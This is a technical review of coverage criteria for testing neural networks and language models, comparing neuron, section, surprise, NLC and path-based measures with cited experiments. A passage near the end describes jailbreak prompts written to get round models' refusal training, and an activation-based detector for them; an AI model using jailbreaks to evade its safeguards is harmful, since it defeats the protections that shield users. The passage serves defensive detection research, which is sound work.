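Neuron 1 and the decision neuron change sign while neurons 2 and 3 don't, so these two inputs cover the pair of neuron 1 and the decision neuron. But neuron 1 did not cause the decision neuron to change sign. If neuron 1 had switched off and nothing else had changed, the decision neuron's sum would have gone from 0.8 to 0, which still counts as positive. The −14 comes entirely from neuron 2, whose activation rose from 0 to 2 without changing sign. Ordinary MC/DC isolates the effect of one condition by keeping the others exactly the same. Sign-sign coverage fixes only the other neurons' signs, so it gives much weaker evidence that one neuron affects another.

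Three variants replace one or both sign changes with a change in value, such as a rise of at least some amount d, where the developer decides what size of change matters. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) names the four criteria SS, SV, VS and VV, where S stands for sign and V for value. Value-sign coverage, for example, requires the condition neuron's value to change and the decision neuron's sign to flip while no neuron in the earlier layer changes sign. It catches decisions that flip because of changes in size alone.

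Sekhon and Fleming extend this to groups of three neurons, two from one layer and one from the next. The tests must produce every on-or-off combination of any two neurons in each group. This would require the clown picture if the nose and red neurons were in the same layer. On three small networks that read digits, 550 generated inputs reached 98.5% neuron coverage on average but only 31% coverage under this criterion.

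### Ten thousand neurons

The lists get long quickly. For a network with 10,000 neurons, arranged in ten layers of 1,000 with every neuron connected to the whole of the next layer, the totals are:

| Criterion | Number of objectives |
|---|---|
| Neuron, strong neuron activation or top-k neuron coverage | 10,000 each |
| Boundary coverage | 20,000 |
| Sign-sign coverage | 9 million |
| Section coverage, k = 1,000 | 10 million |
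| Sekhon and Fleming's groups of three | 4.5 billion groups |

Networks can have many more than ten thousand neurons. ResNet-50, the largest network that Ma and colleagues tested, has 94,059 by their count, so section coverage with k = 10,000 has about 941 million objectives. As with mutants, one test can meet many objectives, because one image gives an activation for every neuron. Full section coverage with k = 1,000 needs at least 1,000 tests, however many neurons the network has.

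Testers can shorten the list by treating a group of neurons as a single unit. Sun and colleagues define their criteria for such groups, and the 2022 overview applies them to feature maps, which are sets of neurons that detect the same pattern in different parts of an image. The list also goes out of date sooner than it would for ordinary code, because retraining the network changes its weights and therefore the activation ranges that define the sections. A tester then has to draw up the objectives again.

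### Surprise coverage

Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, object that these criteria only count neurons that satisfy some condition, which gives little information about any single input. An activation just above the training range counts the same as one far beyond it. They instead record each input's activation trace, the list of activations it produces in the chosen neurons, and give the input one score for how unusual that trace is compared with those from the training data.

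They offer two versions of the score. Likelihood-based surprise estimates how densely the training traces cluster around the new one, and takes minus the logarithm of that density, so an input in a sparse region gets a high score. Distance-based surprise is a ratio:

surprise = a ÷ b

Here a is the distance from the new trace to the nearest training trace that the network puts in the same class, and b is the distance from that training trace to the nearest one in any other class. In the two-neuron example, image 3 has the trace (6.5, 5). Suppose the nearest training trace in its class is (6.5, 3), which is 2 away, and the nearest training trace to (6.5, 3) in any other class is (2.5, 3), which is 4 away. The surprise is then 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. The second version works only for networks that sort inputs into classes, so it does not suit one that outputs a steering angle.

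To turn the scores into coverage, the tester picks an upper limit U and divides the range from 0 to U into n equal buckets:

surprise coverage = buckets that contain at least one test's score ÷ n

With U = 2 and n = 4, image 3 falls in the first bucket. If the other two images scored 0.3 and 1.2, the suite would reach two of the four buckets, or 50%.

Kim, Feldt and Yoo acknowledge that this is far from ordinary coverage. An input can be arbitrarily surprising, so the list of objectives needs an upper limit U, just as path coverage needs a limit on loop repetitions. Without U, a tester could raise the coverage score by showing photographs of traffic signs to a network that classifies animals. Each test falls in only one of the n buckets, so full coverage needs at least n tests. Two unrelated images, such as a cat and a truck, meet the same objective if their surprise scores fall in the same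 bucket. The tester chooses n, so the number of objectives doesn't depend on the size of the network.

### Combinations of input features

Input distribution coverage, which Dola, Dwyer and Soffa published in 2023, bases its test objectives on features of the inputs, not on the tested network's neurons. Kim and colleagues describe the method in their 2026 review. A second network, a variational autoencoder, learns to compress each input into a short list of numbers and to rebuild the input from them. For pictures of digits, one number might represent slant and another the thickness of the stroke. The objectives are combinations of these features, such as a strong slant with a thin stroke.

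Testers of ordinary software use the same approach for programs with many settings. They test every pair of setting values because testing every combination would take too long. Suppose that the autoencoder produces ten features and the tester divides each feature's values into four ranges. There are 45 pairs of features with 16 combinations of ranges each, which makes 720 objectives. Covering every combination of all ten features would make more than a million objectives. Each test covers 45 of the pair objectives, one for each pair, so at least 16 tests are necessary.

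The list of objectives depends only on the inputs, so it stays the same when a developer retrains or replaces the network. This is close to Pezzè and Young's advice to start from the specification. Using only the inputs also means that a good network and a broken one get the same score from the same tests. The objectives can be only as meaningful as the features the autoencoder learned.

### A score without a list

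Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, argue that a neuron is not the network's equivalent of a statement. A statement that doesn't run has no effect on the result, but a neuron below the threshold still passes its activation to the next layer. Neurons in a layer also rise and fall together, and their combined pattern carries information. Yuan and colleagues trained a classifier with two neurons in its last shared layer and plotted their outputs for each digit. Images of the digit 1 alone maximized the pair's neuron coverage.

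Their replacement, neural coverage (NLC), works on whole layers:

1. For each neuron, calculate the variance of its activation over the tests, which is the average squared distance from its mean.
2. For each pair of neurons in the layer, calculate the covariance, which is the average product of their distances from their means. It is positive if the two tend to rise together and negative if one rises as the other falls.
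3. Add up the absolute values of all these numbers, counting each covariance twice, and divide by m², where m is the number of neurons in the layer.
4. Add the results for all the layers.

As a formula, with cov(i, j) for the covariance of neurons i and j, and with a neuron's variance as its covariance with itself:

NLC = sum over layers of [ (1 ÷ m²) × sum over all i and j of |cov(i, j)| ]

NLC does not require the tester to choose a threshold, k, bucket size or upper limit. Yuan and colleagues found the older criteria very sensitive to such settings, with little guidance on how to choose them. NLC is also quick to update, since a new batch of tests requires only the stored means, covariances and number of earlier tests. Distance-based surprise compares each test with all the training data, and took over 12 hours for a single suite on a network trained with a million photographs.

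Yuan and colleagues also argue that scores on the older criteria rise with the number of tests rather than their variety. They compared 10,000 ordinary test images with 100,000 images made by adding random noise to 100 of them. On a ResNet-50 network, the ordinary images raised section coverage (k = 100) by 8.5 percentage points over what the training data had covered, while the noisy copies raised it by 28.4. NLC rose by 1.03 for the ordinary images and by 0.47 for the noisy copies.

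### The reply

In their review, Kim and colleagues mainly argue that NLC should not be called a coverage criterion. (Two of the five, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, had proposed surprise coverage, one of the measures NLC was meant to improve on.) Their first objection is that adding tests can lower the score. If two tests give a neuron activations of +10 and −10, the mean is 0 and the variance is 100. Adding two tests with activations of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25) ÷ 4 = 62.5, even though the suite still contains the original two tests.

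Yuan and colleagues anticipated this, so they update the score only when a new test raises it. But the score then depends on the order of the tests. If the tests with +5 and −5 come second, they are ignored and the score stays at 100. If they come first, the score starts at 25 and rises only to 62.5 when the other two are added. Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times and found that the highest and lowest scores differed by 0.84% to 4.22% for three networks trained on small images, and by 7.46% to 10.42% for three trained on larger photographs. Differences of this size could change which of two similar suites scores higher.

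The second objection is that adding up covariances doesn't measure how much of the space of activations the tests reach. Suppose that two images give a pair of neurons the activations (0, 0) and (2, 2). Both variances are 1 and the covariance is 1, so the layer's NLC is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4 = 1. Now add images with (0, 2) and (2, 0), so that the suite contains every combination. The variances are still 1, but the covariance falls to 0 and the score drops to 0.5. NLC would therefore ignore the two images on which the neurons differ, even though it is meant to capture how neurons behave together.

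Kim and colleagues suggest replacing the sum with the determinant of the table of covariances, which measures the volume that the activations spread over. For two neurons, the determinant is the product of the variances minus the square of the covariance, so it rises from 0 to 1 when the two extra images are added. But it takes longer to compute, and it is zero for any layer with a neuron whose activation never changes. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it would not solve the other problems.

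Their third objection is that one layer dominates the score. The last layer supplied over 89% of it on every network they tried. Variance grows with the square of the activations, so a layer whose activations are ten times larger counts a hundred times more. This conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' aim of combining information from every layer. One could still defend it on the grounds that the deepest layers hold the most meaningful features, and surprise measures often use only the deepest layer. Kim and colleagues recommend reporting each layer separately, but then one suite may be better on one layer and worse on another, with neither better overall.

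They also dispute the experiment with noisy copies, because it assumes that the ordinary test images must score higher. Noise that looks trivial to a person can change a network's activations substantially. When they compared histograms of activations, those for copies of 100 varied images were close to the histogram for the full test set, as were those for 100 images chosen at random. The histograms for copies of 100 similar images were over a hundred times further away. However, an averaged histogram is a crude measure of variety, and few developers would accept noisy copies of 100 photographs in place of 10,000 different ones. Yuan and colleagues' result still shows that adding noisy copies of the same images can raise section coverage, even if their ranking isn't a fair test of every criterion.

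The deeper disagreement is about what a coverage measure is for. NLC has no list of objectives and no maximum score, so a score of 1.03 can't be converted into a percentage, and developers can't identify a missing objective, prove it infeasible or decide that it isn't worth a test. Yuan and colleagues reply that coverage of networks isn't comparable to coverage of code, and that developers should push the score as high as they can. Kim and colleagues accept this for automated test generators, which need only a number that improves as the search makes progress. But developers can't use the score to decide when to stop testing.

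The older criteria avoid these problems only because they impose thresholds and sections on activations that have no natural divisions. Kim and colleagues leave open whether a continuous measure could work without thresholds or sections. One candidate is the volume of the region that the tests' activations occupy, which would never shrink when someone adds a test and wouldn't depend on the order of the tests. But volumes are hard to compute for layers with thousands of neurons, and the result would still not be an easily interpreted percentage.

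## Why does full coverage fail as a goal for neural networks?

A coverage criterion that counts objectives has to divide each neuron's range of activation values into intervals. Almost any test suite reaches full coverage if the intervals are wide. Making them narrow leaves some that no test reaches, and nobody can tell whether any input could reach them.

### Full coverage from one kind of input

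Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, measured coverage on language models, including BERT, a 2018 model with about 110 million weights. They trained BERT to classify texts, ran it on 5,000 texts that it classified correctly, and averaged each neuron's activation over the words of each text. Neuron coverage was 100% with a threshold of 0.25 and 99.9% with a threshold of 0.5.

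Another experiment used 2,500 texts that all had the same correct label. If the task is to sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, and the suite contains only favourable ones, a broken model that calls every review favourable will pass every test. Yet suites with a single label reached 99.9% neuron coverage on BERT at the threshold of 0.25.

A threshold of 0.75 works better on BERT, where 5,000 texts with one label reached 67.5% coverage and 5,000 texts split evenly between two labels reached 83%. But at the same threshold, the balanced suite reached only 37% on a larger model, Llama 2. To find a threshold that separates good suites from bad ones, a tester must already know which suites are good.

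Pei and colleagues ran into the same limit when they introduced neuron coverage, because the complete test set for their malicious PDF detectors reached 100%. A tester aiming only for full coverage would stop there, even if the detectors still made mistakes. Marijan and Gotlieb (2022), in *Software Testing for Machine Learning*, cite a finding by Sun and colleagues that test suites with full neuron coverage are easy to find even for networks that fail on trivial adversarial inputs. An adversarial input is an ordinary input with a small change, often too small for a person to notice, that makes the network give a wrong answer.

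### Ranges that may be out of reach

Section coverage is harder to complete. The 5,000 texts covered 99.6% of sections in BERT with ten sections per neuron, and 93% with 100. Adding 5,000 slightly altered texts raised coverage with 100 sections to about 96%. Covering the remaining 4% may require different tests, or may be impossible.

Deciding whether any input puts a given neuron's activation in a given range is an NP-complete problem for networks whose neurons replace negative sums with zero. Marijan and Gotlieb attribute the hardness result to Katz and colleagues (2017), who studied how to prove properties of such networks. A small construction shows where the difficulty comes from. Take a formula made of true-or-false variables:

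(p or q) and (not p or not q) and (p or not q) and (not p or q)

No choice of p and q makes all four parts true. Now build a network that takes p and q as numbers from 0 to 1, with 1 standing for true:

1. For each part, add up its terms, using 1 − p for "not p", and cap the total at 1. Neurons can do this, because capping s at 1 is the same as calculating 1 − max(0, 1 − s).
2. For each input, calculate a penalty that is zero only when the input is exactly 0 or 1. For p, the penalty is 0.1 − max(0, 0.1 − p) − max(0, p − 0.9).
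3. In the last neuron, add the four scores and subtract the penalties.

The last neuron reaches 4 only if every part scores 1 and both inputs are exactly 0 or 1, in which case the formula is true. Setting p and q to 0.5 gives each part a score of 1, but the two penalties reduce the total to 3.8. The formula has no solution, so an activation of 4 is infeasible, and proving that it is infeasible requires proving that the formula has no solution. The same construction works for any formula of this kind, so a fast method for deciding which activations are reachable would also solve the satisfiability problem, which makes loop-free code hard to analyse.

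This is easier in principle than for ordinary software, where the general question is undecidable, but the networks are too big in practice. Each neuron whose output can be either zero or positive may double the number of cases to consider. Marijan and Gotlieb describe Reluplex, a tool built by Katz and colleagues, as limited to small networks.

An exact answer would also count invalid inputs. A network for reading digits accepts any grid of pixel values, so a solver might prove a range reachable by producing a grid that looks like static. The tester wants to know whether a valid input reaches the range. To check that, a solver would need a precise description of which grids are pictures of digits, and developers use neural networks for such tasks because nobody can write one.

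### Where the training range ends

Another problem with boundary objectives is that they depend on which inputs set each neuron's range. If 5,000 inputs set the range and a tester runs 5,000 more of the same kind, the chance that the new inputs push a given neuron above its previous maximum is one half, because the highest activation of the 10,000 is equally likely to be in either batch. With 10,000 new inputs, the chance is two-thirds.

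Ren and colleagues found that 5,000 ordinary texts reached between 45% and 50% strong neuron activation coverage on their three main models, and that adding 5,000 adversarial texts raised this to between 62% and 70%. This arithmetic gives similar figures, 50% and 67%, for ranges set by 5,000 inputs. The similarity may be a coincidence, but it suggests that such scores partly reflect how many inputs were used to set the ranges and how many were used to test the model.

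Using all the training data would remove much of this effect, but it is impractical for large models. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) rejected section and boundary coverage for this reason in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*. Storing the internal states for the 8,000 queries in their experiment took 5.2 terabytes, and they estimated that those queries amounted to 0.0002% of the training data. A tester could store only each neuron's minimum and maximum values, but running the model on all its training data to find them would still take far too long.

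### Inputs made to raise the score

Developers can generate inputs to fill the empty pieces, usually by altering existing ones, for example by changing the brightness of a photograph or adding noise. The tool keeps an altered input if it raises coverage. The difficulty is to stop before the picture turns into something else. Duan, Che and Yang (2026), in *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes*, point out that a network does not crash on an invalid input. It classifies anything in the right format. They argue that tools which only maximise coverage produce inputs that drift away from the original data, partly because those tools don't distinguish activations that affect the network's decision from ones that don't. (They were proposing a rival method.)

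Most tools use a simple numerical limit to judge whether an input is valid. *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Wong and colleagues, 2024) accepts an altered image if only a small share of its pixels change, by any amount, or if every change is small. If that share were 2%, 15 pixels in a 28 × 28 image of a digit could go from black to white, which might be enough to close the top of a 4 and make it look like a 9. If the network then answered 9, the tool would report an error, although most people would give the same answer. Li and colleagues also leave out rotation and shifting because these can make an image unrecognisable, yet a slightly tilted digit is a realistic input. The limits therefore accept some invalid inputs and exclude some valid ones.

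Text has the same problem. Ren and colleagues generated test inputs by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. They avoided swapping words because exchanging two nouns can change a sentence's meaning. But changing the tense can also change the right answer. For example, a model may be correct to answer differently for "The shop will open" and "The shop opened".

Pursuing coverage can also make it harder to find errors. Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) took an effective method for producing adversarial images and added a reward for raising neuron coverage. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) reports that the reward made the method worse at finding adversarial images. Kim and colleagues report that, in the Harel-Canada study, the images could also become less natural and coverage could even be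 negatively correlated with finding faults.

### Does higher coverage find more faults?

Most of the experiments compare coverage with an alternative that uses gradients. A gradient, in this setting, is a calculation of how the network's error would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. The simplest method takes one step:

new image = old image + ε × sign of the gradient

Here ε is a small number such as 0.03. A pixel with brightness 0.50 becomes 0.53 if brightening it would increase the error, and 0.47 if darkening it would. A stronger method, PGD, starts from a small random change and takes many such steps, staying within a fixed distance of the original image.

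Yan and colleagues (2020) compared PGD with DeepHunter, a tool that alters images at random and is guided by coverage. PGD was better both at exposing errors and at producing examples for retraining the network to resist them. Yang and colleagues found the same on four datasets and nine networks. They then retrained networks separately on the DeepHunter images that had raised coverage and on those that hadn't, and found no statistically significant difference in how well the retrained networks resisted attack. If coverage identified the more valuable tests, the images that raised it should have helped more, although an input that is good at exposing an error isn't necessarily a good example to learn from.

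Studies of whole test sets also give little support for full coverage as a goal. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes 200 test sets of 1,000 images each for a network that classifies small photographs. Sets with higher sign-sign coverage tended to contain a smaller share of adversarial images (correlation −0.54). *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of how many faults a test set detects. Distance-based surprise coverage had no significant correlation with faults on any dataset or network in the study. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports a positive result, but for a narrower measure that covers only pathways its method had already identified as critical.

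The most favourable evidence for a general criterion comes from Yuan and colleagues, for their neural coverage score (NLC). They reasoned that a good criterion should put test sets in the right order:

- A set of adversarial images that fool the network should score higher than the ordinary 10,000 test images.
- The ordinary images should score higher than 1,000 of them with an adversarial change that was too weak to alter the network's answer.

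Many of the older criteria got the first comparison right, but only NLC got both right. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the older criteria were responding to the unusual pattern of the changes, not to errors.

Kim and colleagues reject both comparisons because coverage and fault-finding are different. In ordinary software, a single test that exposes a fault usually covers much less than a thorough suite in which every test passes. A set of only adversarial images might likewise find many errors while leaving most ordinary behaviour untested, and a low coverage score would then be correct. The correlation of −0.54 could therefore be a sign that the adversarial images exercised a narrow range of behaviour.

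Kim and colleagues also tested the assumption that altered images which cause no errors are weak tests. They used a tool that plants common developer mistakes in a network to generate 101 mutants of a classifier for small photographs. The ordinary test set detected 44 of the mutants, and the set with adversarial changes that left the original network's answers the same detected 46. They explain that such changes push images closer to the point where the network's answer would change, so a slightly different network is more likely to answer differently.

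A gap of two mutants is too small to show that the altered images are better, but they are clearly not useless. The experiment is less relevant to the question of size, because Yuan and colleagues altered only a tenth of the test images, whereas Kim and colleagues describe altering the test set itself.

Separating coverage from fault-finding protects a criterion from unfair comparisons, but Kim and colleagues accept that a criterion would have no purpose if it never led anyone to a fault. They suggest comparing criteria on nested test sets, where each set contains all the tests in the previous one, and checking whether coverage changes as the sets find more faults. Most studies so far have used only adversarial inputs, so they would use real faults or planted ones of many kinds, but no comprehensive collection of real faults in neural networks exists yet.

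After surveying 89 papers, Guo and colleagues list the link between internal coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem. Several groups have reported similar negative results, but most of these results concern the same narrow kind of error.

### What is a fault when no line is wrong?

When a network calls a cat a dog, there may be no faulty part to find. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, argues that such an error cannot be fixed in the usual way because it results from many weights whose individual meanings nobody knows. One error also does not show that the network is defective, since a developer may be satisfied with one wrong answer in 10,000.

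Kim and colleagues note that developers use "fault" more broadly, for mistakes in the code that defines the network or for badly chosen training settings. Marijan and Gotlieb add errors in the training data. These faults have a location and a developer can correct them, but they don't correspond to a particular neuron. If a tenth of the trucks in the training data are labeled "car", the effect could be spread over every layer.

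The usual way to repair a network, retraining it on the inputs it got wrong, is uncertain too. Yang and colleagues found that retraining on images from gradient methods did not fix the errors found by the coverage-guided tool, or vice versa. Earlier work had attributed this to the coverage-guided tool's ability to make other kinds of change, such as rotating and blurring images. But retraining still did not fix the errors when Yang and colleagues limited the tool to the kinds of change that gradient methods can make.

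Testers learn little from a single error, so they have to estimate how often the network fails, and that estimate depends on the mix of tests. Wiesbrock gives the example of a classifier that gets 95% of cats right and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94% accuracy. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the accuracy on cats and dogs chosen at random there would be 90.7%.

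Coverage gives a common case and a rare one equal credit, so a suite built to raise it will contain far more unusual inputs than real use would. That is sensible in a search for unknown problems, but it makes the suite's error rate a poor estimate of how the network will perform. To estimate that, testers need a second, representative sample, which also gives them a stopping rule. If 3,000 randomly chosen inputs from real use produce no errors, a tester who knows nothing about the neurons can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about one in 1,000.

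### Objectives after retraining

Retraining moves the ranges that define the sections, so it can also undo a tester's work on individual objectives. In the earlier example with two neurons, the three images put neuron A's activation in the first and fourth of its four sections. Suppose retraining raises the top of its range from 8 to 10 and the images still produce activations of 1, 7 and 6.5. These activations now fall in the first and third sections. Coverage of the neuron is still 50%, but the fourth section is now empty instead of the third. A tester who had recorded a reason for leaving the third section empty now needs one for the fourth instead.

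Retraining from scratch is worse, because neuron 12 in the new network may not do the same job as neuron 12 in the old one. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their weights, leaves every output unchanged, so a neuron's position doesn't identify its role. Google's system can track a mutant when its line of code moves during review, but neurons have no comparable text to track.

Yang and colleagues imitated the development cycle by repeatedly generating tests and retraining the networks. Network quality did not improve steadily as coverage rose. Based on Kim and colleagues' argument about altered images, it may be better to keep the tests when the objectives go out of date. An image close to the point where the network's answer flips is a good check on whether the next round of training has broken something.

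### Language models

Testers must define a neuron in a language model before they can count neurons. In each block of the model, Ren and colleagues used the outputs of attention, which combines information from different words, and of a second part, which processes each word separately.

Their main experiment tests whether coverage responds to errors or just to any new input. They made two altered versions of 5,000 correctly classified texts. In the first, edits such as "Htow" for "How" did not change the model's answer. In the second, similar edits, such as "medicwne" for "medicine", made the answer wrong. The table shows how many percentage points each version added to the coverage of the original texts, for models that generate text one word at a time.

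| Criterion | Added by harmless changes | Added by changes that cause errors |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| Section coverage, k = 100 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Boundary coverage | 21.6 | 22.1 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 21.8 | 22.6 |

Almost all of the increase in coverage comes from the texts being new. Across all the criteria and types of model, errors added only about 0.3 points more than harmless changes. This difference was often statistically significant, so coverage does carry some information about errors, but too little to judge a test suite.

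Coverage did better at recognising variety. In 30 of 33 settings, it was lowest for a small suite with one label, higher for a larger suite with one label, and highest for a suite with two labels, as expected. A tester could therefore use coverage to choose which texts to pay people to label. Another of their tests relied on the assumption that slightly changed copies of a few texts must score lower than varied originals. Kim and colleagues dispute this kind of assumption.

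Ren and colleagues also used coverage to generate tests. They randomly altered 1,000 texts to produce 10,000 new ones, and 15.89% of these made the models give wrong answers. When they kept the texts that raised neuron coverage and altered those further, the rate was about the same, at 16.04%. Boundary coverage gave 18.15%, and three criteria together gave 20.45%, a clear improvement for about four and a half minutes of extra computing. On translation and summarising, the three criteria together took over two hours. The study compared these methods only with random changes, and Yang and colleagues' results on images suggest that gradient methods would be harder to beat.

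A coverage criterion can also fail by counting nearly every input as new behaviour. Zhou and colleagues measured how much the coverage of 1,500 ordinary queries grew when they added 500 more. The added queries were either paraphrases of queries already in the suite or jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Paraphrases raised neuron coverage in the attention layers by 3.2% on average, and jailbreaks raised it by 15.2%. Coverage of top-1 patterns, which record the most active neuron in every layer, grew by 33% in both cases. Since 500 is a third of 1,500, nearly every query produced a new pattern, even if it only reworded an earlier one.

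A small network trained to detect jailbreaks from the number of active neurons in each attention layer was right 93.61% of the time on average across three models, compared with 46% to 48% for a filter that looks for improbable text. The network also detected several types of jailbreak that were absent from its training data, though less reliably for some of them.

The detector would be much less useful on real traffic, because most queries are harmless. On Llama 2, it caught 97% of the jailbreaks in its main test and wrongly flagged 4.4% of the ordinary queries. At these rates, if 100 queries in 100,000 are jailbreaks, it would catch 97 of them and raise about 4,400 false alarms. The detector may also be recognising the long, strange templates that jailbreaks often use, since the ordinary queries were plain questions. Testing it on harmless requests written in the same templates would settle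 this.

The detector makes good use of activations, but it judges each query from a handful of counts and doesn't require testers to cover a full list of objectives. Both studies used fairly small open models, with up to 7 billion weights for Ren and colleagues and 27 billion for Zhou and colleagues. Ren and colleagues expect that testers of much larger models will have to select a representative part of the network, because the computation needed grows with the network's size.

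### Old reasons and new ones

Several of these problems are the ones that ordinary software has, in a different form.

| Problem | Ordinary software | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Infeasible objectives | undecidable in general | decidable for common networks, but NP-complete |
| Easy objectives inflate the score | redundant branches and mutants | low thresholds |
| The list is too long | paths, combinations of conditions | patterns, narrow sections, groups of neurons |
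| Missing behaviour has no objective | code that nobody wrote | features that the network never learned |
| Which inputs are valid | usually in the specification | no exact definition |
| What an unmet objective refers to | a place in the code | a range of numbers |
| What a failure leads to | a fault that someone can correct | often nothing that anyone can locate |
| Effect of a change | mostly local | can alter every objective |

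Ren and colleagues found that coverage is a poor guide to how well a finished test suite finds errors but gives some help in choosing the next test, as studies of ordinary software had also found. For ordinary software, though, Hutchins and colleagues found evidence that covering the last few percentage points finds more faults. Nobody has shown the equivalent for networks, and it is hard to say where the last few points would be, since a coarse criterion starts near 100% and a fine one may never get there.

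The more serious problem, in the lower half of the table, is that gaps in neuron coverage are hard to interpret. Aviation engineers can account for every objective their tests miss because someone can read the uncovered line and work out what it is for. If a report shows that no test has put neuron 4,071's activation between 2.3 and 2.4, a developer can't tell what kind of input is missing, whether a valid one exists, or whether the network would behave differently if given one. The developer can sometimes generate an input that fills the gap, but learns little from doing so.

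## Can testing be confined to the neurons and layers that matter?

Developers who can't interpret a gap in neuron coverage may still be able to find out which neurons are worth covering. Kim and colleagues suggest concentrating on the neurons or layers responsible for faulty behaviour and accepting gaps elsewhere, much as developers of ordinary software test critical functions first. This could speed up testing, but Kim and colleagues leave open how much it would miss. That depends on how testers pick the neurons. Some methods pick those that contribute most to the network's answers, while others start from known errors.

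### Tracing an answer back to its neurons

Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020), in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, object that neuron coverage ignores what an activation does. A neuron can be very active and still add nothing to the answer, or push the network towards a different one. They measure each neuron's contribution with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method from research on explaining networks' decisions. It starts with the score behind the network's answer and divides it among the neurons in the previous layer, in proportion to what each added. It then divides each neuron's share among the neurons that feed it, and so on back to the input:

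relevance of j = sum over k of [ (activation of j × weight from j to k) ÷ (total input to k) × relevance of k ]

Here k runs over the neurons in the next layer. The shares in every layer add up to the original score.

Suppose the score for "cat" is 3 × (neuron A) + 0.5 × (neuron B), and a photograph gives A an activation of 2 and B an activation of 4. A contributes 6 to the score of 8 and B contributes 2, so A has three times B's relevance although B is twice as active. If two neurons in the previous layer contributed 1.5 and 0.5 to A's activation, A's relevance of 6 is split between them in the same proportion, as 4.5 and 1.5.

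Importance-driven coverage turns these numbers into test objectives in four steps:

1. Calculate the relevance of every neuron in a chosen layer for each training input, and add up the results for each neuron.
2. Keep the neurons with the highest totals. The main experiments kept between 6 and 12.
3. Sort each of these neurons' training activations into clusters of similar values. An algorithm chooses the number of clusters, which was between two and four in the experiments.
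4. Make an objective of every combination of clusters, taking one cluster from each neuron. A test meets the combination closest to its own activations.

Each cluster can be reached by at least one input, because the clusters come from real activations. Combining clusters can also produce objectives that neuron coverage lacks. If the nose neuron and the red neuron from the clown example were both on the short list, one objective would require a picture that activates both at once.

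The list of neurons has to be short because each added neuron multiplies the number of cluster combinations to test. In the experiments, six neurons gave between 64 and 486 combinations, and twelve gave between 4,096 and 69,984. If all 84 neurons in one layer of a small digit-recognition network had two clusters each, there would be about 1.9 × 10²⁵ combinations.

Even the short lists were hard to cover fully. On LeNet-4, a digit-recognition network with 148 neurons, the 10,000 standard test images covered 58.8% of the combinations for six neurons, 26.9% for eight and 13.5% for ten. With six neurons there were far more images than combinations, so a shortage of tests can't explain the missing 41%. The images may be too alike, or no valid input may produce some of the combinations. For example, if two neurons always rise together, no image will put one in its high cluster and the other in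 its low one. Testing only the important neurons shortens the list, but some of the remaining combinations may still be impossible to produce.

Gerasimou and colleagues tested whether the chosen neurons matter by altering the pixels most relevant to each answer. On LeNet-4, the activations of the important neurons changed by 4.79 on average, compared with 1.09 for randomly chosen neurons. But the same relevance method picked both the pixels and the neurons, so a link between them is unsurprising.

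They also added noisy copies of the test images. Noise in the most relevant pixels always raised coverage more than the same amount in random pixels, while coverage under most older criteria rose more with the random noise. The differences were small, though. On LeNet-4 with six neurons, coverage rose to 65.8% with noise in relevant pixels and 64.2% with random noise, and results typically varied by 2.7 points between runs. Adversarial images generally raised coverage more than harmless noise did.

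These experiments show that the score responds to unusual images, but not that suites with higher scores find more faults. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* compared several criteria with fault counts. It shortlisted importance-driven coverage but left it out of the final selection.

### Following the path of a decision

Switching neurons off is a more direct test of whether they matter. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *NPC*, did this for neurons in every layer. For each input, they rank a layer's neurons by relevance and keep the top ones until these account for a chosen share of the answer's score, such as 80%. The neurons they keep form the input's "critical decision path", which they compare to a route through an ordinary program. (NPC stands for neuron path coverage.)

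They then set the outputs of the path's neurons to zero and counted how many answers changed. They repeated this with all the other neurons set to zero instead. The table gives results for the 80% setting.

| Images | Average share of each layer on the path | Answers changed with the path off | Answers changed with the rest off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 13% | 95.8% | 1.9% |
| Small photographs (VGG16 network) | 13% | 100% | 1.5% |
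| House numbers | 30% | 100% | 1.2% |
| Larger photographs | 52% | 99.8% | 13.9% |

When Xie and colleagues switched off about 87% of the neurons, the network still gave the same answer for 98.5% of the small photographs, so a small part of a network can evidently be enough for a single answer. But the path they left on contains only neurons that support the answer. Switching off the rest also removes the evidence against it, so the method itself produces some of this stability. On the larger photographs, the hardest of the four tasks, the path took up more than half of each layer, so it did not narrow the network much.

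Every input has its own path, so Xie and colleagues group the training inputs that the network puts in the same class, sort their paths into clusters and merge each cluster into one typical path. They compare a new test with each typical path for its class, one layer at a time:

similarity = neurons on both paths ÷ neurons on either path

If the test's path uses neurons 1, 2 and 5 in some layer and the typical path uses neurons 1, 2, 3 and 4, they share two of the five neurons used by either path, so the similarity is 0.4. For each layer of each typical path, Xie and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into 200 buckets, and each bucket is a test objective. A network with ten classes, four typical paths per class and 12 layers would have 96,000 objectives. A second version of the criterion compares the activations along the path instead of the set of neurons on it.

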